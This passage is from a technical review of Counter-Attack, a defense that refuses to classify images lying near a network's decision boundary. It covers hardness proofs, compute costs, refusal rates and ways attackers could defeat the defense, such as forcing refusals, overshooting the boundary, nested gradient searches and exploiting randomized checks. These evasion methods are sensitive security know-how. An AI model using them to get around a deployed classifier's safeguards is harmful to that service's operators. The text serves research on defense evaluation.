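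Wurm points out that when a network's weights are unknown, its equations contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear. Repairing a network by choosing new real-valued weights then belongs to a hierarchy of problems about real numbers, not to Σ₂ᴾ. The reduction above avoids this by restricting the weights to 0 and 1.

Marro and Lombardi offer the theorem as an explanation for why attackers keep breaking new defenses. They add that formulas with "there is" followed by "for all" are in practice much harder to solve than ordinary satisfiability problems. But engineers who train a network can choose its design and change millions of weights freely, rather than having to satisfy an arbitrary rule about the weights, and certified training has produced networks that are provably robust on many images. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every network design and every rule,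 unless P = NP, but it doesn't show that the defenses that failed were instances of this difficulty.

### Counter-Attack

Training has to settle the weights before the defender knows which inputs will arrive. Once the weights are fixed and an input is given, the remaining question is whether that input has an adversarial example within the radius, and an exact attack answers it. Counter-Attack classifies an input x as follows:

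1. Run an exact attack on x to find its boundary distance.
2. If the distance is greater than ε, answer with the network's class for x.
3. Otherwise, refuse to answer.

A refused input can go to a person or to a slower, more robust classifier. Counter-Attack refuses exactly the inputs on which the network is not robust, so if the network is robust on none of its inputs, all of them are refused. Marro and Lombardi therefore recommend using Counter-Attack in addition to robust training, not as a replacement for it.

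Earlier defenses also attacked their inputs, but they looked for indirect signs of manipulation. One of the five that Marro discusses assumes that adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to random noise or take unusually many steps to attack. Other researchers had already broken two of the five. Counter-Attack measures the boundary distance directly, so it assumes nothing about what adversarial examples look like.

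### Why small changes cannot fool it

Suppose an attacker changes an input x to x′, which is within ε of x but which the network puts in a different class. Distance is symmetric, so x is also within ε of x′, and because their classes differ, x is an adversarial example for x′. The boundary distance of x′ is therefore at most ε, so Counter-Attack does not return a class for x′.

The proof works for any classifier and any symmetric distance, and it does not rely on NP-hardness or any other limit on the attacker's computing power. In this range, hardness hurts only the defender, who has to run the exact attack. The guarantee does not cover refusals, which an attacker may still be able to cause.

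As printed, Theorem 4.1 states that attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" ε fail, but this should be "less than or equal to". The proof in the appendix covers only radii up to ε, and Marro and Lombardi also analyze attacks with a larger radius, which can succeed.

The guarantee also extends to other norms, although the radius may shrink. If Counter-Attack uses L2 with ε = 1 on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, it also stops all L1 attacks up to radius 1. It stops all L∞ attacks up to radius 1/√3,072, or about 0.018 (4.6 brightness levels out of 255).

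If Counter-Attack answers the original input, the attacker has to move even further. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two inputs with different classes are more than 2ε apart if the classifier is robust within ε of both. Otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need to have both classes.

### A classifier on the number line

The function sign(x) assigns the class "positive" to numbers above 0, "negative" to numbers below 0, and "zero" to 0. For any nonzero x, the nearest number with a different class is 0, so the boundary distance is |x|. With ε = 1, Counter-Attack returns "positive" above 1 and "negative" below −1, and rejects everything from −1 to 1.

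An attacker who starts at 1.5 with a budget of 1 can reach any number from 0.5 to 2.5. Counter-Attack refuses the numbers up to 1 and correctly answers "positive" for the rest, so the attacker can cause a refusal but not a wrong answer. With a budget of 2.6, the attacker can reach −1.1, which is 1.1 from the boundary, so Counter-Attack answers "negative" and the attack succeeds.

| Starting point | Response at the start | Budget needed without the defense | Budget needed with it |
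|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | refuses | 0.01 | more than 1.01 |
| 0.5 | refuses | 0.5 | more than 1.5 |
| 1.01 | "positive" | 1.01 | more than 2.01 |
| 1.5 | "positive" | 1.5 | more than 2.5 |

The first row shows that ε is the best possible guarantee for arbitrary starting points, and the third row shows that 2ε is the best possible guarantee for starting points that Counter-Attack answers.

On the number line, the defense always adds ε to the budget the attacker needs. With more inputs it can add more, because the attacker has to find a point where everything within distance ε belongs to the wrong class. If a region of the wrong class is too small to contain such a point, the classifier refuses every input in it. Some of the planted adversarial examples in SoundnessBench lie in regions so small that the classifier would refuse them even with a very small ε.

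### Attacks with a larger radius

To beat Counter-Attack, an attacker with a radius ε′ greater than ε needs an x′ within ε′ of the starting point. The network must put x′ in a different class from the starting point, and every input within ε of x′ must share that new class. This is again a question of the form "there is ... such that for all ...", but now the attacker must find a point that withstands every perturbation. Marro and Lombardi prove that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks (Theorem 4.3).

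The reduction uses the same kind of formula as before, with two groups of variables. Each network input now stands for one variable from each group:

| Value of the input | Variable from the first group | Variable from the second group |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and ¼ | false | false |
| between ¼ and ½ | false | true |
| between ½ and ¾ | true | false |
| between ¾ and 1 | true | true |

In one example, the network has a single input, the attack starts at ½ with ε′ = ½, and ε = 0.4. The network puts ½ and every value for which the formula is true in class 1. It puts everything else in class 0, including the borders between the other ranges and all values outside them.

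The attacker needs a point in class 0 that has no point of class 1 within 0.4. The point must therefore be more than 0.4 away from ½, either below 0.1 or above 0.9. Choosing between these two ranges fixes the variable from the first group. Counter-Attack's own attack can reach both values of the other variable, but it can't cross ½ to change the first. So Counter-Attack returns an answer only if the formula is false for both values of the second variable.

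Suppose the formula is true exactly when the first variable is true. The attacker submits 0, every value within 0.4 is in class 0, and the attack succeeds. Now suppose the formula is true when exactly one of the two variables is true. If the attacker submits 0, Counter-Attack finds 0.3, which represents a false first variable and a true second one and is in class 1. If the attacker submits 1, Counter-Attack finds 0.7. Counter-Attack rejects both inputs, and the attacker has no other options.

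In this construction, Counter-Attack also rejects the starting point, since ¼ is in class 0 and only 0.25 away from ½. The proof therefore doesn't directly cover attacks that start from an input the defense would accept. Such an attack would need a budget above 0.8, by the result about 2ε, but the budget here is 0.5.

One extra input t closes this gap. The network puts a point in class 1 if t is below 0 or if any original input is at most −½ or at least 1½. The attack starts with t at −½ and the original inputs at ½, and has a budget of 1. Every point within 0.4 of the start has a negative t, so Counter-Attack answers "class 1" at the start. To get the answer "class 0", the attacker must still set the original inputs near 0 or 1, and the rest of the argument works as before. Attacking inputs that Counter-Attack answers is therefore Σ₂ᴾ-hard too.

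Marro and Lombardi caution that the theorem concerns the worst case, and they expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool when ε′ is much larger than ε.

### Why the gap cannot be wider

An attacker can always guess an input and run the defended classifier on it to see whether the attack succeeds. The guess adds one existential quantifier, so attacking a classifier is at most one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than running it (Marro and Lombardi, Corollary 3.6).

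If a defended classifier runs in polynomial time, attacking it is a problem in NP and so cannot be Σ₂ᴾ-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. To make attacks that hard, the defender has to accept a classifier that is slow in the worst case.

| Defender's task | Complexity for the defender | Complexity for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Run an ordinary ReLU network | polynomial time | NP-complete |
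| Find robust weights | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |
| Run Counter-Attack | NP-hard | impossible up to ε, Σ₂ᴾ-complete beyond |

Counter-Attack makes both running the classifier and attacking it one level harder, so the gap between them stays at one level, as in an ordinary network. Marro and Lombardi compare the last two rows and conclude that Counter-Attack reverses the attacker's advantage, but fast attacks succeed against ordinary networks despite the same gap. Counter-Attack's firm advantage over an ordinary network is its guarantee up to ε, which doesn't depend on hardness.

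### Using a heuristic attack inside the defense

To save time, the defender can replace the exact attack with a heuristic one. If the heuristic finds an adversarial example within ε, the network is not robust at that input, so every refusal is justified. But a failed heuristic attack doesn't prove robustness, so Counter-Attack answers some inputs that it should refuse, and the guarantee up to ε no longer holds.

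Suppose the inner attack in the sign example overestimates every distance by 10%. An attacker who starts at 0.05 and moves by 1 reaches −0.95. The inner attack returns a distance of 1.045, which exceeds ε, so Counter-Attack answers "negative". With the exact distance of 0.95, it would have refused.

If the defender knows that the error never exceeds 10%, raising the threshold from ε to 1.1ε restores the guarantee. But unless P = NP, no fast attack has such an error limit for every network. Marro and Lombardi instead estimate a correction from their UG100 measurements, in which a pool of heuristic attacks overestimated distances by a few percent on average. They fit a linear formula that should exceed the true distance for only 1% of images. On images not used for the fit, it exceeded the true distance for between 0.9% and 1.3% of images in 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack settings,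 and for 4.1% in the remaining one. However, these were ordinary test images, and an attacker can search for inputs on which the correction fails.

A fast inner attack also removes the Σ₂ᴾ-hardness, because the defended classifier then runs in polynomial time and attacking it is a problem in NP. Marro's thesis nevertheless claims Σ₂ᴾ-completeness for inner attacks that run in polynomial time. The proof replaces the result of the inner attack with a statement about all inputs within a radius, but the two are equivalent only if the attack is exact. The 2023 theorem avoids this problem by assuming an exact check.

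### Using a lower bound instead

The defender can also quickly compute a lower bound on the boundary distance and answer only if the bound is greater than ε. Every answer is then certified, so the guarantee up to ε holds in full. However, the defense also refuses some inputs on which the network is robust.

In the two-neuron network, for example, the simple interval estimate from the first section couldn't certify (−1, 0) at radius 1.4, although there is no adversarial example within that radius. A defense that relied on this estimate would refuse the input unnecessarily, while Counter-Attack with an exact attack would answer.

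*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes an early check of this kind. It constructs a convex region larger than the set of outputs the attacker could produce and containing all of them, then tests whether the class stays the same throughout the region. The check flags every adversarial example in the test set, but it may also flag harmless inputs.

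Leino and colleagues build the refusal into the network as an additional class. For each output i, they compute a number Kᵢ that limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the network picks class j, with output yⱼ, it compares yⱼ with the largest value of

yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε

among the other classes. This is the highest value that a competing output could reach if it rose as fast as possible and yⱼ fell as fast as possible. The network answers only if yⱼ is greater.

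A two-output version of the sign classifier computes x for "positive" and −x for "negative", so both limits are 1. With ε = 1, the comparison value at x = 1.5 is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. This is less than 1.5, so the network classifies the input as "positive". At x = 0.8, the comparison value is 1.2, which is greater than 0.8, so the network rejects the input. Like Counter-Attack, the network classifies an input as "positive" exactly when x is greater than 1. If the computed limits were 2 instead of 1, the comparison value at x = 1.5 would be 2.5, and the network would reject a safe input.

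The limits are the same for all inputs, so the defender computes them once after training, and each check then adds almost no computation. On ordinary networks the limits are usually far too high to be useful, so Leino and colleagues train the network to keep them low by counting each refusal during training as an error. On MNIST with an L2 radius of 1.58, their network correctly classified and certified 63% of the test images, and refused or misclassified the rest.

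| Inner method | When the defense refuses | When it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attack | the network is not robust at this input | the network is robust at this input |
| Heuristic attack | the network is not robust at this input | the network may or may not be robust |
| Lower bound | the network may or may not be robust | the network is robust at this input |

A defender can combine all three methods. The defender first runs a heuristic attack and refuses to answer if the attack succeeds. If it fails, a lower bound may justify answering. Only inputs that neither method settles need an exact attack, and if that attack runs out of time, the defender must refuse to answer, because otherwise the guarantee would no longer hold.

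## Testing whether the defense protects in practice

Marro and Lombardi present Counter-Attack as a proof of concept. They measured how well heuristic attacks estimate the distance to the decision boundary, but they did not try to fool a classifier that Counter-Attack protects. As of December 2026, nobody else appears to have published such a test. Measurements on similar networks and defenses still allow rough estimates of how much computation Counter-Attack needs and how often it would refuse to answer, and they suggest what an attacker would try first.

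### The cost of a check on every query

An ordinary desktop processor takes about 8 milliseconds to run a CIFAR classifier once, according to *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023). At that speed, a service answering a million queries a day uses a little over two hours of processor time each day.

In UG100, finding the exact boundary distance took about 1.1 core-hours for each pair of image and network. At that rate, a million checks a day would keep about 46,000 processor cores running continuously. Counter-Attack would need less computation, because it only has to check whether the distance exceeds ε. Tjeng and colleagues ran this easier check on MNIST images in 3.5 seconds on average, using eight cores and a small network produced by certified training. A million queries a day would then need about 40 eight-core machines. For an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, the check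 took 136 seconds on average, so the same number of queries would need about 1,600 machines.

The networks that can be checked exactly are also much less accurate than the ones people would want to protect. The best of the nine CIFAR-10 networks in UG100 classifies 55.81% of the test images correctly. Melis and colleagues adversarially trained a far more accurate network, but α,β-CROWN could not certify it on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Counter-Attack refuses an input whenever its check times out, so it might refuse almost every input on such a network.

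The defender must run the check on every honest query, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service can add to this computation by submitting inputs on which the solver is slow. A single such query can occupy the solver for up to the full time limit, which was two hours for the main solver runs in UG100.

A heuristic check takes much less computation but is still slow. If the service must answer within a tenth of a second, the desktop processor has time for about 11 more runs of the network after classifying the image. A gradient step takes roughly as long as three runs, so the check gets three or four steps, whereas the faster settings in UG100 allow 100 or 200 for most attacks. Marro and Lombardi also tested attacks limited to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 calls to the network and found that DeepFool gave adequate results with very few. But 100 calls still take at least 100 times as much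 computation as classifying the image, and better hardware doesn't change that ratio.

### How many honest inputs it refuses

Marro and Lombardi's *UG100 Dataset* (2022) contains the exact distances for all their networks, so anyone can calculate how many images Counter-Attack would refuse at a given radius. Their article plots the distances but gives no refusal rates, and the networks are too inaccurate to be typical.

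Published results for accurate networks give a better estimate. If a network classifies an image correctly but an attack succeeds within the radius, Counter-Attack with an exact check refuses that image. The refusal rate is therefore at least the ordinary accuracy minus the accuracy under attack. It is higher if Counter-Attack also refuses misclassified images, or if the attack missed some adversarial examples.

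Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained some of the most robust classifiers for small images. The lower refusal rate in the table below assumes that Counter-Attack answers every misclassified image, and the higher rate assumes that it refuses them all. Both rates assume that AutoAttack missed no adversarial examples.

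| Data and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Withstands AutoAttack | Images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% | 11–14% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 21–25% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% | 38–56% |

Counter-Attack would refuse more images on most networks trained for robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers at an L∞ radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, they all have an ordinary accuracy of at least 82%, but their accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 27% to 64%. Counter-Attack would therefore refuse at least 18% of the images on the most robust of these networks and at least 55% on the least robust. On CIFAR-100, it would refuse at least 25% and 63%, respectively.

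A service that runs the network by Wu and colleagues on a million CIFAR-10 images a day would refuse more than 200,000 of them. If people review the refused images at ten seconds each, the work would occupy about 72 people full time.

An attacker can increase the workload by forcing refusals. An image at distance D from the decision boundary is refused if it is moved toward the boundary by D − ε, so an attacker with a budget of ε can force a refusal for every image whose distance is at most 2ε. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary attack and stop it early.

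### Moving further past the boundary

Counter-Attack never gives a wrong answer within ε of an input that the network classifies correctly, but an attacker can succeed with a larger change. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the input (0, 1) has an L∞ boundary distance of 0.5, so Counter-Attack answers "no" if ε is 0.25. If the attacker raises both coordinates by 0.76, past the boundary, the input becomes (0.76, 1.76). The network answers "yes" for every input within 0.25 of this point, so Counter-Attack also answers "yes".

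In any network, the attacker needs a budget of more than D + ε. The straight line from the original input to the new one stays in the original class for at least a distance D, and the new input must be more than ε from the last point on that line in the original class.

An attack on a linear classifier succeeds with any budget above D + ε. The attacker computes the best direction from the weights, as in an ordinary attack, and goes ε further. The "for all" condition makes the problem Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general, but for a linear classifier the distance formula is enough to check it, so the hardness theorem gives such a classifier no protection.

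Marro and Lombardi expect attacks with a radius much larger than ε to be easy. They regard this as an extreme case, in which the defender may have chosen ε badly or the adversarial examples may look very different from genuine inputs. But on a linear classifier, the attack is easy even at the smallest radius where it is possible. If ε is 8/255 and an image is 9/255 from the decision boundary, Counter-Attack answers it, and a change of slightly more than 17/255 is enough to produce a wrong answer.

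Trained networks are not linear, and it is an open question how much harder that makes them to attack in this way. If a network is nearly linear over a distance of D + ε, the same method should work. If it curves, the nearest region of the wrong class may be too thin to contain a point more than ε from its edge, and the attacker would then have to find a wider region.

One way to search for a wider region is to nest two gradient searches. The inner search looks for the point within ε of the current candidate where the wrong class is weakest, and the outer search moves the candidate to strengthen the wrong class at that point. With 100 outer steps of 20 inner steps each, this takes 2,000 gradient computations, or about 48 seconds on the desktop processor. The search might fail on some networks, but the Σ₂ᴾ theorem gives no reason to expect failure on trained ones, since its proof uses networks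 built from logical formulas.

The attacker doesn't have to prove that a candidate works, either. They can submit it, and Counter-Attack will run the exact check using the defender's compute. If Counter-Attack returns the wrong class, the attack has succeeded. If it rejects the candidate, the attacker can try another. Limiting the number of queries would help the defender, but an attacker with a copy of the network can use a fast attack to discard most bad candidates before submitting any.

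If the radius is large enough, the attacker can submit a picture of something else. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, mentions a defense for MNIST that its designers tested at an L2 radius of 8.9. That radius is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit, so no defense could reliably withstand attacks of that size.

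### Fooling a heuristic check

If Counter-Attack uses a heuristic check, the attacker can also succeed within ε by finding a misclassified input on which the defender's own attack finds nothing within ε. Marro acknowledges in the thesis that Counter-Attack offers no theoretical guarantee against this, but argues that it still has two advantages: the defender knows the network exactly, while the attacker may have only an approximate copy, and the attacker has to simulate the check on every candidate.

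Neither advantage is large if the weights are public or the attacker has stolen them. Suppose the check uses 100 calls to the network per candidate and the attacker tries 1,000 candidates. Checking them all takes 100,000 calls, or about 13 minutes on the desktop processor at 8 milliseconds per call.

The geometry helps the defender more. Suppose the original image has a boundary distance of D. Everything closer to it than D is in the original class, so any adversarial example within ε of the image has a boundary distance of at most ε − D. To let it through, the check has to overestimate this distance by a factor of more than

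ε / (ε − D)

For ε = 8/255, an image with D = 1/255 requires an overestimate of more than 14%, and one with D = 4/255 requires more than a factor of 2. The average error of the attack pools in UG100 was 2 to 5%, but an attacker needs only one input with a large error. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, often missed an adversarial example that was 30% closer. This overestimates the distance by a factor of 1.43, which would be enough for images with D up to about 2.4/255.

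Many attacks start from a random point, so the check may also give different results for the same input. If it misses an adversarial example 5% of the time, an attacker who submits that example 60 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Using the same random numbers every time prevents this, but an attacker who learns them can look for an input on which the check always fails.

Marro and Lombardi's correction lowers the estimated distance before comparing it with ε. Lowering it more means missing fewer adversarial examples but refusing more honest inputs. In the thesis, Marro recommends multiplying the correction by a fixed safety factor and warns that a more complex formula, such as a neural network, may add new flaws. Marro also suggests using a weak but predictable attack, since a constant error is easy to correct.

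Earlier detectors have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Many of the methods failed even against attackers who knew nothing about the detector. The detectors relied on properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples from natural images, but Carlini and Wagner showed that adversarial examples need not have those properties.

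Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke one of the earlier defenses that attack their own inputs. Marro notes that their attack searched for an input that was misclassified and also passed the detector's test, and expects the same approach to work against three similar defenses that nobody had yet broken.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* shows how much adapting an attack to a defense can change the result. Its experiments used an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, protected by a defense that was active while the classifier answered queries. Adapting two standard attacks to this defense raised one's success rate from 0% to 93% of images and the other's from 7% to 85%.

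Counter-Attack has a better foundation than these detectors. With a heuristic check, however, it still relies on the assumption that a particular attack will find the boundary, and only an attack designed for that check can test that assumption.

### What a detector implies about classification

Tramèr offers a way to judge claims about a detector without attacking the detector. In the article, a detector is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on an image at radius ε if it classifies the unchanged image correctly and, for every changed version within ε, either gives the correct class or refuses. Refusing the unchanged image counts as an error, so a detector that refuses everything is not robust on any image.

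Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust on the same images at radius ε/2. Given an input, the classifier does the following:

1. Run the detector. If it answers, return its answer.
2. If it refuses, search within ε/2 of the input for any point that the detector answers, and return that answer.
3. If there is no such point, pick a class at random.

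Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. If the detector rejects the result, the search in step 2 always finds a point that the detector classifies, because the original image is such a point and lies within ε/2. Any point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector is robust within that distance, so the label it gives the point is correct.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one message into the other. If at most one bit has flipped, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearer message.

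The search in step 2 may take exponential time, so the classifier is impractical. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that data limits robustness more than computing time does. For example, adversarial training can already make a network robust on every CIFAR-10 training image, but not on new images. A detector is therefore suspicious if it implies a far more robust classifier than anyone has trained.

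Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best available at the time. Here are some of the results, including one for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Data and norm | Detector's radius | Detector's claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
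| CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The claims are implausible mainly because most designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. The comparison can expose an exaggerated claim, but a modest claim can pass it and still be false. For example, the detector by Roth and colleagues, in the last row, passes, but Hosseini and colleagues had already fooled it in 2019.

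The reverse construction is Counter-Attack with a check at radius ε/2. Tramèr proves that it is robust at radius ε on every image where the original classifier is robust at ε/2. The same doubling follows from the result by Leino and colleagues. A defender who wants to protect answered images against changes of up to 8/255 therefore needs to check only up to 4/255, which leads to fewer refusals. Images that Counter-Attack refuses from the start don't get this protection, because a change of less than 8/255 might turn the refusal into a wrong answer.

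Counter-Attack thus turns the network's existing robustness into protection at twice the radius by refusing to classify some inputs. Certified defenses, whose robustness is proven, show almost exactly the same doubling. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compares a classifier with a certified accuracy of 39% at radius 4/255 and 33% at 8/255 with a detector that has 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Tramèr cautions that the reduction is less informative for certified defenses, because unlimited computing time clearly helps with certification.

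The same comparison would apply to any future test of Counter-Attack with a fast check. The CIFAR-10 network by Wu and colleagues has a robust accuracy of about 75% against AutoAttack at radius 8/255. If someone reported that adding Counter-Attack gave 90% at 16/255, counting refusals of changed images as successes, this would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. It would be more likely that the attacks in the test were too weak than that robust accuracy had risen from about 75% to 90%.
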